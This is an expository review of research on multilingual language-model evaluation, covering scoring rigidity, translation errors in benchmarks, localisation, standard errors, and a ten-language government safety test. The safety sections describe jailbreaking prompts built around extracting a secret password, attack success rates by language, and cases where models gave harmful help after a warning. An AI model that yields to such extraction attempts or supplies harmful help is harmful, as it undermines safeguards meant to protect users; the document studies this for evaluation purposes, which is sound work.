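Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 sets of instructions that varied, for example, in whether the answer options were labelled with letters or numbers.

The most striking case was Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When Hua and colleagues scored the model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 sets of instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an AI judge scored its written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different instructions from 0.30 to 0.92.

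Better scoring still left some rankings unstable. On GPQA Diamond, a harder benchmark, it raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the MATH benchmark, an AI judge wasn't necessary, because a rule-based script that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 sets of instructions or wrong under all of them. Hua and colleagues conclude that the instructions have minimal impact on correctness, but the result depended on the instructions for the other 27%, and for nearly half the questions on GPQA Diamond. Faghih and colleagues also found that such changes can occur while the average score stays steady.

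Hua and colleagues also varied only the instructions, not the questions. Their objection is therefore convincing for the very large swings in earlier work, but it doesn't show that rewording a question is harmless. The objection may apply in part to the results of Lunardi and colleagues, who took each model's most probable next token as its answer. The six models that stayed near 25% may have been unable to answer in the required format.

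### The wording of the answer options

When evaluators score a multiple-choice test by probability, they often calculate how likely the model is to produce the exact text of each option. The score can then depend on the wording of the options as well as the question. A model trained mainly on Brazilian Portuguese would assign a higher probability to *ônibus* ("bus") than to the European word, *autocarro*, and could lose a point if the correct option used *autocarro*.

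Janeiro and colleagues measured this by training their own models on the same documents. One set of models read 120 billion tokens of English text, and the other read a machine translation of it into Spanish. They then proposed a scoring method, ParaEval, that gives each option up to six phrasings and keeps the best:

score of an option = highest log P(phrasing | question) among its phrasings

They did this for the wrong options too, so the right one gained no advantage. The table shows the English model's lead over the Spanish one, in points, first with standard scoring and then with ParaEval.

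| Benchmark | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.7 → 0.5 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 3.4 → 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.1 → 0.0 | 1.9 → 0.5 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.8 → −0.2 | 1.3 → 0.3 | 1.6 → 0.5 |

A second experiment compared two models trained on English. Janeiro and colleagues translated the English training text into Spanish and back, then trained another model on the result. This model scored 40.1% on HellaSwag, while a model trained on the original text scored 44.5%. With ParaEval, the model trained on back-translated text scored higher, at 42.7% compared with 41.5%. The style of the training text alone had therefore produced the 4.4-point gap on HellaSwag, which is larger than any gap in the table.

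Janeiro and colleagues say the models have identical knowledge, which goes too far. The models were trained on the same documents, but they may not have learned the same facts from them, and the translation may have lost some information. On HellaSwag, ParaEval may also have shrunk the gap just by making the test noisier, since it lowered the scores of both the English and the Spanish models. On MMLU it raised both while nearly closing the gap, which is better evidence that the wording of the options caused the gap. On TriviaQA, where the models had to write their answers, accepting more phrasings reduced the gap without closing it, from 6.1 to 4.4 points for the smallest models and from 6.1 to 2.2 for the largest.

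### Correcting a translated mathematics test

Scoring faults can be worse in translation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found this in MGSM, a widely used set of 250 English school mathematics problems that professionals translated into ten languages. GPT-5 at first scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French, a language with plenty of training data.

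One cause was the script that extracted the final number from each answer. It parsed numbers using English notation, so it read "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and "60,00" (sixty) as 6000.

The other cause was the translation. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the price, but the German version discounts each additional glass. Another problem is to find how many girls are not in the scouts, but in German it is to find how many are. In a third, the German version has an orange costing "5 times less" than a watermelon instead of 5 less. A model that solved these German problems correctly would be marked wrong.

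Peter and colleagues tested the two corrections separately and together. GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0% to 90.0% with better extraction alone, to 88.0% with corrected questions alone, and to 98.4% with both. Its English score also rose, to 99.6%, because they had reworded 22 faulty or ambiguous English questions. The gap between English and French therefore fell from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, which is equivalent to three questions.

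| Model and language | Gap from English before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

Most of the Bengali gap came from errors in answer extraction. Gemma often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, and its score on the same questions rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the extraction script could recognise them. But the Swahili gaps for the two smaller models in the table hardly changed, so these models are probably worse at solving the problems in Swahili.

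The way Peter and colleagues chose which questions to correct makes the strongest models look slightly too good. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to retranslate questions that most strong models had failed in translation, then tested the models again. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English question. A question that was difficult in French for a real linguistic reason could therefore become easier. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the changes, most of which improved clarity and precision, while fewer corrected wrong numbers or facts.

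This objection makes the near-perfect final scores weak evidence that no gap remains, but it doesn't apply to the extraction script, which alone accounted for 10 points of the French gap. The method also missed some mistranslations because strong models solved the questions anyway. One German problem said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and Peter and colleagues found the error only by reading the question themselves. They also acknowledge that MGSM is now so easy for strong models that a harder test could still show large gaps.

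### A gap that remains in harder tasks

In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to translate tasks in which a model acts as an assistant on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the ten other languages. Across all seven models tested, this gap ranged from 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points.

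Translation errors again contributed to the failures. One task referred to calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese translations used words for a job title, and Claude failed all three attempts in each of those languages. It succeeded every time in English and Indonesian.

To find out how common such errors were, Caciolai and colleagues had AI agents compare failed attempts at translated tasks with successful attempts in English. For Claude, they attributed 55% of the gap between English and translated scores to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to grading. Five human annotators agreed with the cause assigned in 128 of 140 sampled cases.

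Translation accounted for 59% of failures on tasks that Claude never solved in a given language, but 75% of failures came from the model on tasks that it solved in only some attempts. Counting only complete failures would therefore make translation appear responsible for most of the gap.

Even the 55% may overstate how much worse Claude is in other languages. The comparison started from tasks Claude had solved in English, and an agent that succeeds only half the time will often pass in English and fail elsewhere by chance. Each task also had only one translation per language, so a failure attributed to the model might not have occurred with another, equally correct wording.

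Making the model larger didn't clearly reduce the gap between English and the other languages. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the gap grew from 8.1 points in the smallest version tested to 12.7 in the largest. But the largest version was also much better in English, and the gap was slightly smaller as a share of its English success rate. Its success rate in the other languages was about 60% of its rate in English, compared with 55% for the smallest version.

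### Translating questions and answers separately

*Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) criticises earlier translations of knowledge tests, such as Global-MMLU, for translating questions separately from their answer options. In languages such as Ukrainian, the options may then not fit the question grammatically. Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages, was translated with Google Translate, and people corrected only about 20% of the texts.

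Grammatical gender can also give the answer away in translation. For example, an invented English test item might have the sentence "Ana told Marko the result because ___ was curious" and the options "Ana" and "Marko". In Serbian, "was curious" must be either masculine (*bio radoznao*) or feminine (*bila radoznala*), so the correct form reveals the answer. If the translator chooses the wrong gender, the grammar points to the wrong answer.

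Yukhymenko and colleagues translated four benchmarks into up to eight Eastern and Southern European languages, keeping each question and its options together. For most of the material, they had a language model write several translations, then combine them or choose and correct the best one. They compared the scores of medium-sized models, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the new and existing translations.

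| Benchmark | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Winogrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | +3.42 points |
| ARC-Challenge | +2.35 |
| HellaSwag | +1.63 |
| MMLU | +0.94 |

They treat the higher scores as further evidence of better translations. This is weak evidence, because a translation that gives away the answer also raises scores. If the old version of Winogrande had often given away the answer, a better translation should have lowered the scores. The increase suggests that misleading or ungrammatical sentences in the old version affected scores more than giveaways did, but the averages can't show this directly. Separate evidence of quality comes from an AI judge that compared the new Ukrainian version of MMLU with the Global-MMLU version. It preferred the new version for 8,750 of about 14,000 questions and the Global-MMLU version for 2,016.

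Automatic translation wasn't always the best choice. In Bulgarian, models scored higher on an older version of Winogrande that professional translators had worked on. The choice between two careful translations can therefore change a score by a few points, about as much as rewording a question in English.

### Correct translations that sound unnatural

An accurate translation can still read like a translation, a style linguists call translationese. It may follow the source language's word order too closely, or use phrases that people understand but would never choose. If models perform worse on translationese than on ordinary text, translated tests will underestimate their ability. The tests may instead overestimate it if the training data included a lot of translated text.

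Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, studied translationese in training prompts, so their results apply only indirectly to test prompts. For each of 12 languages, they translated 10,000 English prompts from real users. Gemma 3 27B then rewrote the translations to sound more natural. In further versions, it also adapted them to the local culture or made them harder. In one German example, the natural version replaced "Thanksgiving" with *Erntedankfest*, the German harvest festival, while the culturally adapted version asked about Christmas.

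Gemma also wrote the answers. Mora and colleagues then trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. The table shows the copies' average accuracy.

| Training prompts | Global-MMLU | Extended MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| More natural | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| More natural and culturally adapted | 57.9% | 66.0% |
| More natural and more difficult | 54.5% | 65.1% |

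Making the prompts more natural had almost no effect on these test scores, but a larger effect on the quality of longer texts. An AI judge preferred the creative writing of the model trained on natural prompts in 63.8% of comparisons with the model trained on translated prompts. Multiple-choice tests probably can't measure this improvement, since the model only has to select an option.

Cultural adaptation improved both scores much more, but the reason is uncertain. On Global-MMLU, the gain was about 7% on questions that depend on culture and 2% on the others, which suggests that the cultural content mattered. But the same model also gained almost 10 points in school mathematics, which requires little cultural knowledge. Gemma's rewriting probably also changed other things about the prompts, such as how detailed they were.

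Mora and colleagues changed the models' training and kept the tests fixed, so they did not directly test how translationese in a benchmark affects scores. A direct test would compare one model's scores on awkward and natural translations with the same meaning. Mora and colleagues also point out that their tests of open-ended writing used translated prompts, which could favour models trained on translations.

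### Questions that depend on culture

Even when a question about American law is translated perfectly into Swahili, it still tests whether a model can use knowledge about the United States, an ability that may be of little use to someone in Tanzania. This is why Global-MMLU separates questions that depend on cultural knowledge from those that don't.

An invented example shows how this separation can affect a ranking. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 300 depend on culture.

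| | Other questions (700) | Culturally dependent (300) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 71.0% |
| Model B | 74% | 66% | 71.6% |

Model B is slightly ahead overall, but a company that wants a model for science homework should probably choose A, which leads by 6 points on questions that don't depend on culture. The overall ranking depends on how many culturally dependent questions the test includes. If it had only 200, A would lead overall, by 74.0% to 72.4%.

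B's lead on the culturally dependent questions also doesn't show that it can answer questions about the user's culture, because those questions come from an English test. Measuring local knowledge would require new questions about each place, but then scores in different languages would come from different questions.

Localised mathematics problems are a compromise because they change details such as names and currencies but keep the calculation. Azime and colleagues found a drop of up to 9% between literal and localised versions. This is more than rewording typically causes, but it is the largest of several differences, and the largest tends to be large by chance. Testing a second literal translation of the same problems would show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar names and currencies and how much from ordinary variation in wording.

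Localisation can also invalidate the answer key. In the phone tasks, a program checks whether the assistant took the right actions, such as inviting the right people to a meeting. Caciolai and colleagues translated the tasks without localising them, partly so they could keep the original checks.

### The uncertainty of a score from one wording

Evaluators often report a standard error with a benchmark score. It estimates how much the score would typically vary if they drew a different set of similar questions. For an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 questions, it is:

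√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 points

This figure leaves out the choice of wording. Suppose that evaluators could write the test in many equally good ways, and that the model's score would vary between them with a standard deviation of 3 points. If s is the standard error from the choice of questions, w the standard deviation from wording and m the number of wordings, the total is:

total standard error = √(s² + w²/m)

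With one wording, this gives √(1.45² + 3²) = 3.3 points, more than twice the figure evaluators would normally report. Averaging over nine wordings reduces it to √(1.45² + 3²/9) = 1.8 points.

| Design | From the choice of questions | From wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one wording | 1.45 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 questions, one wording | 0.46 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 questions, nine wordings | 1.45 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

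Increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to 10,000 barely reduces the total error, because all the questions share the same wording. Using nine wordings of the original 1,000 questions takes slightly fewer model runs and reduces the error much more.

This calculation applies to choices that affect the whole test, such as its instructions, the translator's style or the way the test writes numbers. It does not apply to variation that is independent from question to question. If 200 of the 1,000 questions each had an even chance of being answered correctly, depending on its own wording, their combined effect on the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. The usual standard error of 1.45 points already includes this variation, and both figures shrink as the number of questions grows.

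The 3 points are an assumption that evaluators should replace with a measurement. When Hua and colleagues tested models on ARC-Challenge with an AI judge, the standard deviation between sets of instructions was 0.5 to 2 points. A standard deviation of 0.5 points would raise the total from 1.45 to 1.53, so a single set of instructions would be enough. With rigid scoring, the standard deviation was 28 points for one model, which makes any single score almost meaningless. These standard deviations come from changing instructions in English, so they can't replace a comparison of several translations.

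Comparisons between languages are less certain still, because both scores have an error. Suppose a model scores 75% in English and 70% in Hindi, each on 1,000 questions with one wording, and scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points in both languages. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the 5-point gap is 4.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With nine wordings in each language, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, and the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual threshold. Using the same questions in both languages would normally reduce the error from the choice of questions, but not the error from wording.

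Averaging scores across wordings helps only when the wordings have different faults. Suppose a translator gets a number wrong in 30 of the 1,000 Hindi questions, and an evaluator then makes nine rewordings from that translation, all of which contain the same errors. If the model would have solved 70% of the questions with the right numbers, it loses 21 correct answers because its answers to the 30 faulty questions don't match the key. Its expected score on every version is then 67.9% instead of 70%, and averaging doesn't change that. The nine results could agree closely while all being 2.1 points too low. To find the errors, someone would have to compare the Hindi questions with the English originals, or have a second translator work from the originals without seeing the first translation.

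## A ten-language safety test by government institutes

A mathematics problem has the same correct answer in every language, but in a safety test someone has to decide whether each response is acceptable. Leading up to February 2025, government AI safety institutes ran such a test in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the work, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) announced the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

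The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, of which 251 tested jailbreaking, 148 privacy, and 100 each intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A typical jailbreaking prompt contains a password that the model is told to keep secret, followed by an attempt to make the model reveal it.

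The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts with human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. An AI judge and human annotators from the institutes then labelled each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and as a refusal or not. Where they disagreed, the institutes used the human label.

### Acceptability by language and type of harm

On average, annotators accepted 85.1% of the responses from one model and 73.7% from the other. In every language, they accepted more than 80% of the better model's responses and more than 60% of the other's. Acceptance rates in all languages were within about 10–15% of the English rate.

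Vij and colleagues understate the larger gaps when they describe the other languages as lagging slightly behind English. If 90% of responses were acceptable in English and 78% in another language, the share of unacceptable responses would more than double, from 10% to 22%.

The models performed worst on jailbreaking and generally best on intellectual property. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

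| Language | Results on jailbreaking prompts |
|---|---|
| Japanese | Attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time on one model and 33% on the other, compared with 26.3% and 23% in English |
| Korean | 98 attacks succeeded only in Korean, and 29 only in English |
| French | Both models did 8 to 10 points worse than in English |
| Mandarin | 65% of one model's responses and 67% of the other's were acceptable |

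The Japanese figure of 63.7% implies an acceptability of 36%, well below the "about half" reported in the main text. Japan's institute also ran its own tests, which may explain the difference.

Jailbreaking prompts made up 36% of the full set, so a language's overall score depends heavily on whether its set included them. The Cantonese and Farsi sets had none. A model that handled 50% of the jailbreaking prompts and 95% of the others acceptably would score 79% on the full set, but 95% on a set without jailbreaking prompts. The institutes say they may have left languages with partial sets out of the headline figures. The overall scores for Cantonese and Farsi should not be ranked against the rest.

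English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored 14 points lower. French and English differed by only about 1% overall, because the models did worse in French on jailbreaking but 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information. There were only 36 of those questions, so a gap of 6 to 8 points is two or three responses.

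When a response was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the institutes checked whether the responses really differed or the annotators had applied different standards. More than 80% of these mismatches came from real differences in content, which Vij and colleagues find encouraging because it suggests that annotators were fairly consistent. But the language may not have caused those differences, since a different wording or a second run of the same prompt can also change a response. Comparing two English runs in the same way would have shown how many mismatches occur when the language stays the same.

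### How the form of the prompts entered the results

The institutes told translators to keep proper names such as "Jane Smith" unchanged. The Farsi sentences therefore mixed right-to-left script with English names in Latin letters. Canada's institute, which wrote the Farsi chapter, could not tell how much this mixture affected the responses.

Translating the names caused problems too. The Cantonese prompts used Hong Kong versions of Japanese celebrities' names, and the models sometimes failed to recognise the person and gave irrelevant information. In Telugu, a model turned Atsushi Kuwata of Bunkyo High School into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School". Translators treated names differently, so the test sets differed in more than language.

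Many of the names came from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset that supplied 48 of the privacy prompts. One prompt asks whether a named pupil is Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. The question is sensitive because the Ainu have faced discrimination, but an annotator in another country may not know this. The Telugu translators worked from an English translation of the Japanese, so any mistake in the English carried over into Telugu.

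The exercise tested Farsi only with prompts in formal language. People may well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which differs substantially, so the Farsi results may not apply to ordinary messages.

A single word can also change how harmful a request seems. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay translation used the more neutral *menyalin* ("to copy"). If the model complied more readily in Malay, the milder wording could be the reason.

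In another case, the correct response depended on local law. One prompt assumed that *The Waste Land*, a poem by T. S. Eliot, was under copyright. The Cantonese annotator was judging responses for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Helping someone copy the poem would be legal there, so even a perfect translation of the prompt would not test whether a model respects copyright.

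The models also often answered in the wrong language. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. These responses show how a model handles requests in Telugu or Cantonese, but not how safely it writes in those languages.

Poor comprehension can raise a safety score. Many Telugu responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. In a French test, the model was told not to discuss space travel, then asked to decode a hidden question about the first crewed Moon landing. It wrongly decoded this as a question about the largest country in the world, so its response counted as acceptable. The institutes defined an acceptable response as both safe and relevant, but evidently did not always enforce relevance.

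Which part of a prompt is translated may also matter. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a clear effect on refusals in one of four models, though most of its comparisons were not statistically significant.

### Indirect refusals and the AI judge

English refusals often begin with "I cannot". In Farsi, the models tended to explain the problem first and refuse later, or to offer a legal alternative without refusing. When asked about creating malware, one model called it unethical in English, but in Farsi it gave general information about software development. According to Vij and colleagues, responses in French, Korean and Japanese also avoided direct refusals, which can seem impolite in those cultures. Counting standard refusal phrases, as Oppong and colleagues did in African languages, would miss many responses like these.

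The AI judge also missed some refusals. In Farsi, it recognised them only at the start of a response. Japan's institute published counts for 400 prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property.

| | One model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised by the AI judge | 67 | 150 |
| Unacceptable responses, according to people | 81 | 30 |
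| Of these, recognised by the AI judge | 41 | 11 |

The judge never rejected a response that the annotators had accepted, but it missed about half of one model's unacceptable responses and nearly two-thirds of the other's. If the institutes had relied on the judge alone, they would have rated 90% of the first model's responses to these prompts acceptable, instead of 80%. This 10-point error is as large as many of the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure.

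In other languages too, the judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Overall, the judge and the annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), followed by Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, the disagreement rate was 5% or less.

These percentages may largely reflect disagreements about refusals. In the French chapter, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases, but disagreed about refusals in 8% of responses outside the jailbreaking set. For an evaluator who only needs to know whether responses are harmful, the judge could therefore be more reliable in French than the overall figure suggests.

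The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have biased their labels toward the judge's and made the judge appear more accurate.

### Why the institutes called literal translation insufficient

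The institutes concluded from these experiences that literal translation is not enough and that prompts should fit each language and culture. They recommend adapting names, places and literary references, and in one chapter they suggest agreeing in advance on verbs and nouns with the right connotations.

The examples are enough to support this conclusion as far as the test's validity is concerned. No experiment is needed to establish that the copyright prompt did not test what it was supposed to test in Canada. The exercise could not show whether localisation would change the scores, because it had no matched literal and localised versions of the same prompts. LoDNA has such pairs, and it showed almost no difference between them in the probability of a standard refusal phrase. Localised prompts could therefore be more realistic without producing noticeably different results.

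The recommendation also covers several kinds of change. Replacing the Malay word for "copy" with the one for "forge" corrects a translation error, writing informal Farsi changes the register, and replacing a Japanese school with a Kenyan one is localisation in the strict sense. If an institute made all three changes and the score changed, it would not know which had caused the difference.

The results come from a single run in each language. The institutes ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese prompts twice and judged the runs consistent enough, but they do not report how much the scores varied. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current models. The problems with names, register and local law are in the prompts, so a newer model would not remove them.

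### The later exercise with AI agents

The institutes applied some of these lessons in their next exercise, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a file system to carry out a task. The institutes translated 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, along with 132 simulated tools, from English into eight languages. This time, they used two AI judges and kept the judges' verdicts separate from the human annotators' sheets.

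The agents' pass rates were far lower than the chat models'. One agent passed 33–57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other 14–35%. English was slightly ahead overall, at about 40%, but only because one agent did better in it. The scores combine safety with competence, because on some harmless tasks an agent also failed if it refused or could not operate the tools. The lower pass rates therefore don't show that agents are less safe by the same amount.

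Translation caused a new kind of error. A tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. Some institutes adapted tasks to the local culture, but not consistently. The exercise again used a single run and didn't have literal and localised versions of the same tasks, so it couldn't measure the effect of adaptation either.

Disagreement between the judges and the annotators rose when the annotators could not see the judges' verdicts. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%, compared with a maximum of 18.9% in the first exercise. Hiding the verdicts is only one possible reason for the increase, because the tasks were also more complicated and the judges were different. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators,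 but in Mandarin both judges were stricter.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) counted three published joint exercises, including a pilot in November 2024, and found no later one. They also found that the institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but the lead institute ran and scored them with its own tools. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice a faulty judge in Kiswahili had little control over it.

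Neither of the two multilingual exercises examined the models' internal features, although the public weights of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 would have allowed it. For closed models, usually only the developer can check these features. The developer could report the results in its system card, the safety report published with a new model. To allow comparison between languages, the card would need to give the miss rate in each language for any feature the developer uses to monitor the model, measured on checked translations and rewordings as in Karne's study.

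### How much depends on the judge

The institutes recommend testing different judge models, instructions and instruction languages before relying on a judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open models as judges in 27 languages, 20 of them African. It compared nine ways of prompting a judge, such as asking for its reasoning before the score or translating its instructions into the language of the text. The texts were translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems, and none came from a safety test.

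Most of the texts were reference answers written by people, so a reliable judge should have given high scores in every language. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompt 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from the combination of the two, so a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's.

On a scale from 1 to 5, translating the instructions raised the average score from Gemma 3 27B by 0.83 points and lowered the average from Aya Expanse 32B by 0.32. Aya's scores for the same Yoruba texts fell by 2.16 points, more than half the length of the scale.

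Much of Gemma's increase may have come from replacing one unsuitable prompt. With the basic English instructions, it had scored the texts much lower than the other judges did, while its scores under the other strategies were in the normal range. Faulty translations could explain part of Aya's decline, because native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages.

On translations in high-resource languages (those with plenty of data), the judges agreed moderately about which prompts produced higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.46. They hardly agreed at all in low-resource languages (0.04), which Mehrabi and colleagues describe as a deterioration. On summaries, the correlation was negative even in high-resource languages (−0.30), so the amount of data can't be the only cause of disagreement.

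In an exercise like the one led by Singapore, using the same judge and instructions in every language therefore does not guarantee the same standard. An institute would have to compare the judge with human annotators in each language, and do so again whenever it changed the judge or its prompt.

### A test with literal and localised versions side by side

To measure the effect of localisation, a future exercise could use four forms of each prompt: the English original, a literal translation, a localised version in the target language, and an English translation of the localised version. Suppose the acceptability rates for English and Swahili were as follows (the numbers are invented).

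| Content of the request | In English | In Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% (literal) |
| Localised | 88% | 70% (localised) |

The literal set shows whether the model handles the same request equally well in both languages, and here it does 10 points worse in Swahili. But if the prompts mention Japanese schools or read like translations, the 80% score may be a poor estimate of how well it handles requests from people in Kenya or Tanzania.

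The localised set gives a better estimate for those users, in this case 70%. The fair comparison is with the English translation of the localised prompts, which gives a gap of 18 points. Comparing the 70% with the 90% for the original English would be misleading, because both the language and the content differ.

Comparing the two sets within each language shows that localisation lowers acceptability by 10 points in Swahili but only 2 in English. The local content alone therefore accounts for little of the decline, and the model seems to have particular difficulty with local requests in Swahili.

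That conclusion would still require testing a second literal translation, as with the localised mathematics problems. If that translation scored 72%, wording alone could account for most of the 10-point drop. A second localised version would show how much the score depends on one localiser's choices.

The comparison works only if the localised request is as harmful as the original. A native speaker who did not write the prompts should check this. Local experts should also decide what counts as an acceptable response before the models run. Doing so would have caught the problem with *The Waste Land*. The annotators should not know which version a response came from or what the AI judge decided. With open models, the institutes could also record the active features for all four forms and test whether a feature's failure to activate on the localised version predicts an unacceptable response.

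Even the localised set starts from a list of harms that local testers didn't write. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes a Singaporean challenge that started with local testers instead. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models in regional languages and elicited over 1,000 stereotypes. Tests like this can find harms that a translated list would leave out. But the prompts have no English counterparts, so they can't be used to measure a gap between languages unless someone later translates them into English.

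The paired design might not need more translation than the first exercise. Two literal and two localised versions of each of 150 prompts in nine languages would come to 5,400 texts. That is fewer than the institutes translated, but the localised prompts would also have to be translated into English. Using fewer prompts would make the results less precise. If one literal and one localised version received different verdicts on 18% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about √0.18/√150, or 3.5 points. A 10-point effect of localisation would then be clear in a single language, but a 3-point effect would not.
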